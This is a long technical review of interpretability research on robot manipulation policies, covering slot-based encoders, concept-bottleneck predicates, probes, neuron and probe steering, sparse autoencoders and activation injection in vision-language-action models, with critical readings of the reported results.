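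Next, the system averages the patches for each slot, weighted by the shares:

uⱼ = Σᵢ a(i, j) v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ a(i, j)

where v is another learned function. Finally, a small recurrent network combines uⱼ with the slot's old vector to produce a new one. A slot that began with slightly more of the mug now resembles the mug more closely, so it usually takes a larger share in the next round.

During training, a decoder reconstructs the image from the slots, one region per slot, and the system learns to reduce the difference from the original. Locatello and colleagues trained the decoder to reconstruct pixels. Most of the robot encoders described below are trained to reconstruct the patch vectors of a pretrained vision network instead, which works better on real scenes.

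### What a person can and cannot see

The shares form a mask for each slot, which a program can draw over the camera image. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) shows the masks for a simulated arm beside a cube. One mask covered 122 of the 196 patches, mostly tabletop, while smaller masks covered the cube and the marker for its destination.

The masks show roughly where each slot's information came from, but the slot is still an unnamed vector, in this system a list of 256 numbers. The order of the slots is also meaningless. They start from random values, so the slot that covers the mug in one run may cover the table in the next. A slot also doesn't have to match an object. *LIFD* (2026), which presents a robot policy built on slots, states that its slots have no prescribed one-to-one correspondence with physical objects.

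Masks can also make a slot look more local than it is. Most of these patch vectors come from vision transformers, in which each patch's vector already draws on the rest of the image. A slot whose mask covers only the mug may therefore carry information about the spoon beside it. Li and colleagues argue that competition prevents any slot from taking in the whole image, so the policy can't use scene-wide statistics as a shortcut. Competition does keep a slot from collecting every patch, but the patches it collects may still carry information about the rest of the scene.

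### New lighting, textures and clutter

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of slots on robots. They compared encoders that summarise an image in one vector, encoders that keep a vector for each patch, and encoders that reduce the patches to ten slots. They froze every encoder and trained the same kind of policy on top of each, so that differences in success would come from the encoders. The comparison between the slot encoder and DINOv2 alone is especially useful because the slot encoder, a version of DINOSAUR, adds slot attention to DINOv2's patch vectors.

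Chapin and colleagues tested slots on two simulated benchmarks and a real robot. MetaWorld has simple tabletop tasks, mostly with a single object. LIBERO has scenes in kitchens, offices and living rooms, and its 90-task version tests whether a robot can handle several objects and new combinations of them. LIBERO does not include changes of lighting, texture or clutter, so they used it only under familiar conditions, where slots matched or outperformed the best patch encoders. The real robot, a Franka arm, had to stack bowls in a pan, shut a screwdriver in a drawer, put cans in a bin and place plates in a rack.

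Under familiar conditions, slots pretrained on robot video succeeded in 56% of trials on the Franka arm, on par with ResNet-50, an ordinary image network without slots. Slots pretrained on everyday photographs succeeded in 48%. When Chapin and colleagues pretrained the slots on only one of their three robot datasets, success fell to between 26% and 45%.

Larger differences appeared when they changed the scene:

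| Encoder | Simulation: clutter | Simulation: texture | Simulation: lighting | Franka: clutter | Franka: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| DINOv2 patches | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia patches | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| Slots, photographs | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| Slots, robot video | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

On the real arm, both slot encoders held up much better than the others. In simulation, adding slots to DINOv2 helped with new textures and lighting but reduced success in clutter from 39% to 21%. Averaged over the three simulated changes, the best slot encoder scored 49%, and Theia, which has no slots, scored 47%.

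The real-robot sample was small, with each figure based on 48 trials, 12 on each of four tasks. If those trials were independent, the 95% interval around 56% would run from about 42% to 70%, so either slots or ResNet-50 could be better despite the tie. The gap in clutter, roughly 18 successes against 7, is harder to attribute to chance. But tests of four tasks with one arm can't show how well slots would work in an ordinary kitchen, and the researchers varied the lighting only in simulation.

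An earlier study by the same group, *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), used a low-cost SO-100 arm. In ten trials on each of five tasks, the best slot encoder succeeded 70% of the time and the best patch encoder 50%. One task was folding, but the average doesn't show how well the slot encoder performed on it.

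### When slots merge objects

Chapin and colleagues looked at the masks from cluttered scenes to find out why the robots failed. The slots for the background and the arm hardly changed, but the slots for the target or the gripper now also contained features of the added objects. The researchers call this *slot merging* and attribute it to the fixed number of slots, since some objects have to share a slot when a scene contains more objects than slots.

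More slots should then help, so Chapin and colleagues varied the number without retraining the encoder and trained a new policy each time. In simulated clutter, the success rate was 46% with the usual 10 slots, 34% with 4 and 60% with 20. But without clutter, it fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with 20. They suggest that when there are few objects, the extra slots split them into parts, and the policy then has trouble picking out the vectors it needs.

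A slot may therefore hold one mug, a mug and a spoon, or only a handle. A person can often tell which by looking at the mask. The policy receives a vector in every case, without a flag to show when the vector mixes two objects.

### A cube that the arm can see, and one that it hides

Li and colleagues made a narrower comparison in July 2026, changing only the encoder. In the simulated task PickCube, a Franka arm has to grasp a red cube and carry it to a target. They tested the policy on cube and target positions it had never seen.

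| Encoder output | Vectors from two cameras | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One global feature per image | 2 | 32.6% |
| Coarse patch grid | 32 | 31.7% |
| Full patch grid | 392 | 1.0% |
| Slots | 14 | 55.0% |

The 1.0% result is weak evidence about patch vectors because the full grid used so much graphics memory that the policy could receive only one moment instead of five and predict one action at a time instead of ten. Li and colleagues do not attribute the result to the larger number of vectors. In the remaining comparisons, slots beat two heavily compressed alternatives. The coarse grid had only 16 vectors per camera, which may have lost detail about a small cube. It is still unclear whether slots would beat a full grid that received the same five moments.

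All four policies also received the target's position in each camera image, which the researchers took from the simulator. Without it, the success rate with slots fell from 55.0% to 31.0%. These coordinates therefore improved success about as much as switching from a global feature to slots did. A person can read the coordinates but not the slot vectors.

In a second task, StackCube, the arm has to put a red cube on a green one. The success rate with slots was only 5.3%, and in 144 of 200 trials the arm never grasped the cube. As the arm moved in, it hid the cube from one of the cameras. The encoder processes each image separately and keeps no memory of earlier slots, so it could not recover the cube's position. ECoMEM's rule that an unseen object keeps its last location addresses this problem. Li and colleagues report no results for other encoders on StackCube, so the experiment does not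 show whether a global feature or a patch grid would have done better.

Alexandre Chapin and Liming Chen worked on both this study and the larger one. *Object-Centric Conditioning for Visuomotor Flow Matching* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. Its system, SlotFlow, uses a slot for the object that the robot has to manipulate, together with the object's position in the image. The researchers tested it on a real UR3 arm that had to close a drawer. After a change of tablecloth, SlotFlow succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 55% for an otherwise similar policy without slots. With the drawer in a new position, the figures were 75% and 40%. Each condition had 20 trials, and the researchers trained each policy only once, so some of the difference may come from chance in training.

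### Robustness without readability

These results make a reasonable case that slots help robots cope with some changes, especially new surfaces, but robustness is different from transparency. If a robot still finds the drawer after someone changes the tablecloth, its policy depends less on the tablecloth, but a person inspecting the robot still has only a mask and a few hundred unlabelled numbers to interpret.

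In Chapin and colleagues' test with 20 slots, the extra slots made the robot perform better in cluttered scenes. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the slots broke objects into pieces. If so, the change that improved performance also made the masks harder to read as a list of objects.

Slots do have one advantage over a plain end-to-end policy on the faithfulness test. In the two studies with frozen encoders, everything the policy used from the camera images had to pass through the slots. This isn't true of SlotFlow, whose policy also receives features of the whole image. Even without such a bypass, the policy uses a slot's vector, not the mask that a person sees. If the arm avoids a mug, the mask cannot show whether the vector represents that the mug is near the edge, that it is full, or just a patch of white that often appeared in training when the arm took a detour.

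The grounding test hardly applies to an unnamed slot, because it has no label that could be wrong. The lack of names also makes editing difficult. An operator could delete the mug's slot or replace it with another, but could not set "near edge" to false, because there is no entry for it. Success rates cannot show how either change would affect the arm's movements.

The position that researchers add to each slot is often the easiest part of a slot system to interpret. *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) attaches the centre of each mask to its slot. On MetaWorld, this raised the success rate from 64% to 75%, a larger gain than from adding a bounding box or the whole mask. An operator can check this point against the image and could, in principle, move it.

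### Starting slots from names

STORM also gives each slot a word for the object it is meant to represent. It picks out the nouns in the robot's instruction, adds "robot arm", and uses CLIP's vectors for those words as the slots' starting values. Training rewards each slot for collecting patches that match its word. If the instruction mentions a screwdriver and a drawer, one slot should cover the screwdriver and another the drawer.

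On a real Franka arm, STORM succeeded in 55% of trials under familiar conditions and 42% after visual changes, compared with 40% and 27% for DINOSAUR slots, which have no names. Chapin and colleagues also checked the masks on everyday photographs, where their quality was close to that of a similar method with a much larger language model. That check measured how well the masks separated objects, but not how often the slot for "screwdriver" held the screwdriver while the robot was working, so the names describe only what each slot is meant to hold. The slots also cover only the arm and whatever is mentioned in the instruction, so an unmentioned mug would have no named slot.

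### Turning slots into symbols

In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024) instead looked for names after the slots had formed. They rate ordinary slot attention as only partly inspectable and not revisable, and designed their system to provide both inspectability and revisability without labelled images.

It first splits each slot's vector into blocks, and training encourages different blocks to represent different properties, such as colour or shape. A clustering program then groups the values that each block takes across many images. Each group becomes a symbol, such as A3 for the third group in block A, and the system stores a few typical vectors e with their symbols. To describe a new object, it compares the object's block z with the stored vectors and takes the symbol of the closest:

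symbol(z) = symbol of the eₗ with the smallest distance d(eₗ, z)

A3 still has no meaning to a reader, but a person can now work one out by asking for examples of A3, comparing them with examples of A4, or swapping one symbol for another and having the decoder draw the result. They can also merge two groups that both turn out to be purple, delete a bad group, or add a new one.

The symbols kept most of the useful information. Stammer and colleagues tested them on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes that vary in colour, size and material. After training on 2,000 examples, a classifier identified the objects' properties with 97% accuracy from at most 16 symbols per object, compared with 99% from the original 2,048 numbers. With only 20 training examples, it was more accurate with the symbols (89%) than with the original numbers (79%).

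Small errors still spoiled longer chains of reasoning. In a version of Sudoku with pictures of objects instead of digits, one misread picture can make the puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures for each digit, a solver using the symbols finished about half the puzzles. Corrections by a simulated human raised the share considerably. Corrections by GPT-4 helped when there were few examples but made results worse when there were more, because GPT-4 merged or removed too many groups.

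People's interpretations of the symbols were also incomplete. Stammer and colleagues present three explanations of a network that uses these symbols to sort scenes into classes. A person read the explanation for "large, blue sphere" as "a blue sphere", the one for "small, metal cube" as "a small cube", and the one for "large, gray cube" as "a large gray object". The network may not have needed the missing properties to tell the classes apart, or the person may have missed them. Some symbols combined several concepts, such as one that covered blue, green and purple.

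The same network is a rare case in which editing was tested and worked. In its training images, the colour gray was a misleading clue to the class. When the researchers set the symbols for gray to zero, the network relied on the clue much less and classified new images more accurately. However, the network worked with clean, artificial scenes and did not control a robot.

### Predicates from one label in a hundred

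Finding names afterwards takes human effort, and the groups may not match the concepts that a planner needs. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, used a small number of labels to fix the names from the start. Small networks called heads predict the shape, colour, size, material and position of the object in each slot, and another head predicts whether the slot contains an object. The system turns these predictions into predicates such as color(obj1, red) and, unlike object-centric concept bottlenecks, passes them to a separate program that learns logical rules.

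Every CLEVR image helps train the slots, but only some need concept labels. One percent of the collection is 700 images. In August 2026, the same researchers, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, published an improved version in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*. The new version gives more of each slot's numbers to concepts that are lagging and can build on DINOv2.

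| Images with labels | Size | Shape | Colour | Colour, August version with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 71% | 22% | 37% |
| 5% | 96% | 81% | 44% | 75% |
| 15% | 97% | 84% | 79% | 85% |
| 25% | 98% | 84% | 82% | not reported |
| 100% | 99% | 93% | 91% | not reported |

CLEVR has two sizes, three shapes and eight colours, so guessing would be right 50%, 33% and about 13% of the time. With 1% of the labels, the first system identified size well but colour barely better than chance. A log of its predicates would list size and colour in the same way, with no sign that colour was less reliable.

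Colour was also the weak point when the researchers moved the system to scenes with textured surfaces. After further training on those scenes, it got 91% of shapes right but only 22% of colours. Real kitchens have plenty of patterned and shiny surfaces, so this result is more worrying for robotics than the scores on plain CLEVR objects.

### Where rules with several conditions break

The first study then gave the predicates to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. With 1% of the labels, Popper could learn "there is a yellow sphere", which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to the fairly reliable shape predicate. But it ran out of time on "there is a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which it could learn only with about 25% of the labels. The rule "a blue sphere is in front of a yellow cube" also depends on positions, and Popper failed to learn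 it with 25% of the labels but succeeded with 75%.

Rules with more conditions are more prone to error because every fact they rely on must be correct. The rule about two spheres needs the correct size, colour and shape for each. If errors are independent, multiplying the accuracies gives a 2% chance that all six facts are right with 1% of the labels, 45% with a quarter of them, and 61% with three quarters.

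In a separate test with 15% of the labels, Popper had a perfect F1 score for "a blue sphere and a yellow cube", even though the system got about one colour in five wrong. The score therefore probably means that Popper found the right rule, not that the rule gave the right answer for every image, and a robot needs both. Popper also scored zero on "exactly two metal objects" and "all spheres are blue", even when it received perfect facts, so the rule learner caused those failures, not the slots.

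The system failed more seriously on real photographs of skin lesions, where it had to predict the diagnosis and the part of the body. The rule learners handled the rule "melanoma on the back" almost perfectly when given the true facts. With predicates from the two-slot system, their F1 scores were at most about 0.1, even with 75% of the labels. The system often got the diagnosis right but usually got the body part wrong. A network without slots, which summarised each photograph in one vector, scored about 0.9 with the same share of labels. Dividing an image into objects does not help predict a property of the whole scene, and here it seems to have made the predictions worse.

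The August paper reports up to 94.5% accuracy for the melanoma rule with 15% of the labels, but compares this with the earlier system's F1 scores. Few lesions meet both conditions, so a system that always answered "no" would have high accuracy but an F1 score of zero.

The same problem affects the paper's results on CLEVR. One of the comparison systems identified colours correctly 12% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet a rule learner using that system's predicates was right 96% of the time, averaged over five rules, three of which mention colours. Its accuracy therefore did not reveal that the colour predicate carried almost no information. One possible explanation is that most scenes fail the rules, so answering "no" would usually be correct.

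A more convincing result came from scenes where each class had a misleading clue, such as a particular colour, during training but not afterwards. On the version with three classes, an ordinary end-to-end network's accuracy fell from 100% to 70%, while the August system's, with 5% of the labels, fell from 98% to 97%. Tiwari and colleagues train the August system's concepts separately from its rules, so errors in the final answers can't shift the meaning of "cube" towards "gray cube". With 1% of the labels, however, the system's accuracy averaged only 71% and varied widely between runs.

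Both versions also need someone to set the maximum number of slots in advance. That is easy for CLEVR, whose scenes contain at most ten objects. In a crowded kitchen, a slot might hold parts of both a mug and a bowl. The heads would still assign it one shape, one colour and one position, so the rule learner would receive a description of an object that does not exist.

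## Experiments that open up end-to-end robot policies

Slots left researchers with unnamed vectors to interpret. An ordinary VLA gives them even less to start from, because it does not divide the scene into objects. There is still a strong case that people can inspect one, because everything it uses to choose a movement passes through its activations. Researchers can record every activation, rerun a simulated task from the same starting point and change any activation. They are not limited to looking for concepts chosen before training. If some activations depend on where a mug is, a good enough method should find them.

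### Reading facts with probes

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. To build one for "mug near edge", they would show the VLA many labelled scenes, record the activation vector x at one layer, and choose weights w and an offset b so that

ŷ = w · x + b

is close to 1 when the mug is near the edge and close to 0 when it is not. They would then check the probe on scenes they had held back. The VLA itself stays unchanged.

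Linear probes have extracted spatial relations between objects, the kind of fact a scene graph lists, from OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, which was done by Lu and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes were over 90% accurate. OpenVLA outputs only movements, so it seems to encode some relations that it never has to output.

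Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes on four VLAs to read the position of the robot's hand, the state of its gripper and its next movement. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The probes scored 0.81 to 1.00 for the hand's position and 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation. They did clearly worse on the next movement, especially with data from real robots. Some of the high scores are weak evidence about vision, because most of these models also receive the robot's readings of its own body, and a probe may just recover those readings. OpenVLA received only an image and an instruction, so its score of at least 0.81 for position is better evidence that it inferred the hand's position from the image.

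A probe shows that information is present, but the policy may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave VLAs correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions. A linear probe on the late layers identified the instruction type with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

Like explicit concept models, probes require someone to think of a concept, such as "cracked", and label examples of it. But researchers can add a new probe after the network is trained, as long as the network has learned the concept.

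### Steering with neurons that have names

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and watch how the robot responds. In *steering*, they do this by pushing the activations in a chosen direction while the robot runs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a vision-language-action model (VLA) without training a probe, using the language model inside the VLA to name neurons.

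Each layer of such a model has a block that adds up fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by how active the neuron is:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ

The vector wᵢ belongs to the same space as the model's final output, so a program can list the words that the vector makes most likely. One neuron's list included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Häon and colleagues counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words fitted together. They found such patterns about as often in the VLA π0 as in the language model it came from, even though π0's training rewarded only movements.

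Häon and colleagues then picked 10 or 20 neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. On a real UR5 arm running a related model, π0-FAST, the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and the "slow" neurons produced smaller movements. Adding the same words to the instruction had less effect. The "high" and "fast" neurons made almost no difference compared with leaving the network alone. They suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

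The speed result on the real arm is also limited because it doesn't show that a slowed robot can still finish its task. To compare every version at the same moments, the researchers computed what each altered network would do but had the arm carry out only the unaltered network's movements.

Buurmeijer and colleagues later tried this kind of steering on π0.5 and got similarly one-sided results. Steering kept the lifted object below a height limit in about 74% of simulated trials, but never kept it above a minimum height. Steering meant to make the robot grasp a wine bottle by its base lowered the share of correct grasps from 28% to 3%. The words associated with a neuron are therefore a poor guide to what the robot will do. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can change from one model or task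 to another.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Buurmeijer and colleagues had a more precise method, which uses a probe to decide how hard to push. If the probe's reading ŷ lies outside the desired range, the controller adds

u = (target − ŷ) w / ‖w‖²

to the activations, where the target is the nearest end of the range. This is the smallest change that brings the reading into the range. If the reading is 0.2 and should be at least 0.7, the change raises it to exactly 0.7. If it is already 0.8, the controller does nothing.

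The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the robot's behaviour. As *ObserverBench* (2026) points out, a readout can measure correctly how far a network is from a target and still give an unhelpful direction for moving it there. So Buurmeijer and colleagues counted what a real arm did, in 50 trials per method:

| Desired behaviour | π0.5 unchanged | Extra words in the instruction | Neuron steering | Probe steering |
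|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are the most impressive steering results on a real robot, and the method slowed the network by only about 1%. Still, 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of around 6%. The researchers say the method doesn't guarantee safety, and they checked only whether the arm picked up the chosen object, not whether it completed the blender or oven task.

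The probes were trained on labels from the robot's own earlier trials, which recorded which object it had picked up or how it had grasped the mug. The direction for "banana" therefore predicts that the robot will choose the banana, and may have nothing to do with recognising bananas or with the rule that metal doesn't belong in a blender. An operator can use this direction to make the arm choose the banana, but not to correct the robot when it mistakes a fork for a banana. In a concept bottleneck, an operator can correct what the system has perceived, and the output stage then computes an action from the corrected concepts.

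### Features that nobody chose in advance

Sparse autoencoders avoid having to choose the concept first. In De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck, one of these networks supplied candidate concepts for an image classifier. Applied to a VLA, the SAE's encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list z in which only a few entries, often about 64, are not zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original as closely as it can:

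ĥ = W z + b

Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W is the direction that feature adds to the activations. Researchers name a feature by finding the recorded moments when it is most active and deciding what those moments have in common.

Swann and colleagues did this for OpenVLA and π0.5. In π0.5, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and an *action expert* turns the result into the next 50 movements. The researchers examined 120 randomly chosen features and judged 95 of them interpretable, because these became active at a recognisable event or visual state.

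One feature in PaliGemma was active when the hand was above an object, just before a grasp. When Swann and colleagues added its direction throughout a simulated task, the arm went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Adding another feature, which was active while the arm carried something, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed the basket out of the way. Both effects fit the features' names. Swann and colleagues tested each feature on three tasks and describe the movements but give no success rates. According to Grant and colleagues, the same group has also used SAE features to change which object a real arm picks up when it receives no instruction.

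Most features were less useful than these two. Swann and colleagues separated general features, which appear across many tasks, from memorised ones, which respond to a few training recordings. A simple classifier labelled 97% of π0.5's features as memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89% after training on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot recordings. It labelled 99.6% of OpenVLA's features as memorised. The exact shares are uncertain because the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled features per dataset and sometimes mistook rare general features for memorised ones. The difference between the two datasets is easier to trust. A memorised feature can be easy to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain the robot's behaviour in a new setting.

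Many features that were active at exactly the right moments had little effect or unpredictable effects when the researchers steered with them. Such features are readable once named, but they may not cause the movement. Swann and colleagues therefore test by steering whether each feature stands for a single concept.

### An almost perfect copy that stops the robot

Anyone reading SAE features also needs to know whether they omit anything the robot depends on. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. While the robot worked on simulated LIBERO tasks, they replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captured.

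| Where they put the reconstruction | Variation captured | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (the last) | 99.5% | 68% | 35% |
| π0.5, four PaliGemma layers | 96.3–99.6% | 97% | 96–98% |
| π0.5, four action-expert layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96% | 96–97% |

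At layer 16, the SAE missed only about a thousandth of the variation, yet OpenVLA failed every task. Jin and colleagues trace this to how OpenVLA outputs a movement. It makes seven choices in a row, each from 256 possible values, so a small error can make one choice wrong and affect the choices that follow. The arm usually ended up barely moving, which left the camera image unchanged, so the arm stayed stalled. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a small error in its activations leads to a small error in its movement.

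Grant and colleagues found the same failure in OpenVLA. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the model with continuous outputs, still succeeded in 80% of trials on average with reconstructed activations, down from 95%. But continuous outputs aren't enough on their own. How the SAE is applied also matters, and the best method varies between models. When they averaged the activations over the 50 future movements before applying the SAE to π0.5's action expert, success fell from 90% to 3%. With a separate code for each movement, it was 81%. Averaging worked better for X-VLA (80% against 51%) and made no difference for the small model SmolVLA.

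Jin and colleagues also switched off single features to see which ones mattered. In OpenVLA, they ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at events such as grasps. Switching off one of the top features lowered success by 19 points on average, while switching off random features did no harm. In PaliGemma, no single feature made much difference. In π0.5's action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot, even when the ranking took no account of events. Very little can be learned from this about what those features represent, since removing anything that every movement needs will stop the robot.

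Gentler changes were more informative. Strengthening one action-expert feature by half made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and strengthening another on a different task raised the lift by 7.2 cm. The robot completed all 50 of these trials. However, the first feature came from the randomly chosen comparison group, not from the features that the method had picked out as meaningful. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. When a real arm was told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing selected features made it stop further from the correct chips, but the researchers couldn't reliably control which colour it approached.

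Researchers also have to work out feature names again for each network. Feature 128 means "hand above the object" only in one layer of one trained network, as interpreted by one SAE, whereas on(mug, table) means the same to a reader whichever detector produced it. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), features are hard to compare between robot models because a feature can carry several meanings and differently built networks have no matching parts. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removing a single feature linked to a concept had no effect in 28% of cases for SmolVLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT, probably because several features share the same information.

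### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 trials, nearly all in simulation, with five VLAs and one small policy that takes no instructions. In their main experiment, *activation injection*, they copied activations from one run of the robot into another. This is a much larger change than steering along one direction.

Suppose task A is to put a can of soup in a basket, and task B is to put a bowl on a plate in a different scene. The researchers let the robot complete A and recorded its activations at every moment t. Then they put the robot in scene B, with B's instruction and camera images, and kept overwriting part of the network with the recording:

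H_B(t) ← H_A(t)

If the recorded numbers encoded something like "pick up the target", the arm might use the new images to find the target in scene B. If they encoded "move to this spot", the arm would repeat its path from scene A, whatever was in front of it.

An experiment on π0.5 overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions that represent future movements. It then compared the direction of the arm's movements with that in normal runs of both tasks.

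| Model | Episodes | Movements closer to the injected task | Completed the task in front of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% |

Injecting random numbers of the same size into π0.5 also ruined the task, but the arm's movements were then no closer to one task than to the other, so the content of the recording mattered. Comparing the shapes of whole paths gives a somewhat weaker result than comparing the direction of each movement. In a sample of 338 episodes, 87% of π0.5's paths were closer to the injected task, but only 11 of the 24 paths on long tasks were.

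The other rows need more care. The percentages leave out moments when a movement was about equally similar to both tasks. For X-VLA, these are 60% of the moments, and including them lowers its figure to 39.5%. GR00T's 57% is an average of results ranging from 86% on one set of tasks to 33% on the longest ones. The figure falls to 7% when hand velocity is the measure.

SmolVLA's 52% is also an average. The arm followed the injected task in 79% of episodes when the recording went into SmolVLA's action expert, but in only 26% when it went into the vision-language part, where the arm mostly stalled. Grant and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to SmolVLA's design, in which the action expert repeatedly takes input from the vision-language part, layer by layer. The injection was also weaker because the software let them replace only one of the contributions that each SmolVLA layer makes, while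 in the other VLAs they replaced the layer's whole output.

The headline figure for π0.5 is also less surprising than it looks. Its action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Replacing the last layer's output with recorded values leaves the current images almost no way to affect the movement. Playing back the recorded motor commands would probably have much the same effect. The experiment shows that, by this late stage, the network encodes a movement to a particular place rather than an object to look for, but it can't show that earlier layers failed to detect the object.

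### The arm that let go where the object used to be

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a real UR10e arm running π0.5. They recorded the arm stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. When they injected the block recording while the instruction asked for the toy, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. With the recording and instruction swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. It never switched tasks without injection, and it switched once in 48 trials when they injected random numbers.

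They then moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 cm away and injected the recording again. In 50 of 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper and later released it at the recorded positions, picking up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closing on empty air. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position, so the unmodified policy was evidently able to locate the object from the camera images. The injection kept the policy from using that information. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the random numbers from which π0.5 starts each movement, which makes the replay even closer to a copy.

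A less prominent experiment in the same work gives better evidence that a VLA has something like an editable goal. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and then edited an early layer of PaliGemma, so the rest of the network still had to find the object and plan the movement. Adding a single direction made π0.5 complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 trials, compared to 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. This comes close to meeting the editing test, because the later layers responded to the new goal using the current images.

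This editing is still limited. The researchers computed the direction from runs of the same task in the same scene, so it restored a goal the policy could already achieve. They didn't test whether it could override a conflicting instruction. A single direction never worked in SmolVLA, which needed a separate edit for each word position, and no edit they tried worked well in OpenVLA-OFT. The edit also changes the robot's goal rather than its representation of the mug.

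### What high success rates hid

The VLAs in these experiments succeed over 90% of the time on many LIBERO tasks. But if an object such as a bowl is in nearly the same place in training and testing, we can't tell from the success rate whether a policy finds the bowl or has only learned where it usually stands.

Moving an object can make a policy fail. Grant and colleagues cite a test by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which small changes in object positions reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to 0% on all LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 reached at most 38%. In Grant and colleagues' own example, a policy that reliably put soup in a basket dropped it on the floor after they moved the basket 5 cm. They also cite Quanyi Li's finding that π0 links object names to the places where those objects stood in its demonstrations.

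Grant and colleagues argue from their injection results that this brittleness arises because the action expert stores movements tied to fixed positions. That fits the evidence, but Huang and colleagues (2026), who saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail on real robots in the same way, blame changes in the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes can still read the relevant information with over 99% accuracy, but the result they report at that level is for the type of instruction. A network can represent an instruction perfectly and still misjudge where the bowl is. They also haven't tested whether the movements are tied to the workspace or to the rest of the scene, which would require shifting everything in the simulation together.

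This fault would have been easier to locate in a robot with an explicit map, because a person could check whether the map listed the bowl at its old or new position. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of trials to investigate which part of the VLAs was responsible, and they still disagree. But they discovered the fault itself by moving a basket, without examining the network's internals.

### Robots that write before they act

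Before they move, some policies may write the next subtask, name the relevant objects or draw boxes around them. Grant and colleagues list several such designs, including CoT-VLA and CoA-VLA, as attempts to make robots interpretable from the start. For the mug, such a policy might write "mug near the edge, move it inward first" and then output the movement. A person can read this text without training a probe or naming features.

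The text may not control the arm. If the part that outputs movements also receives the camera images, it can act without using the text, just as ECoMEM's VLA could in principle act without using its memory records. Foutter and colleagues describe a direct test, which is to change the text and leave the image alone, but their evidence from driving models was only correlational. Grant and colleagues intervened on six policies, but none of them writes out its reasoning before acting. There is therefore much less direct evidence that written reasoning drives a robot's movements than there is for steering.

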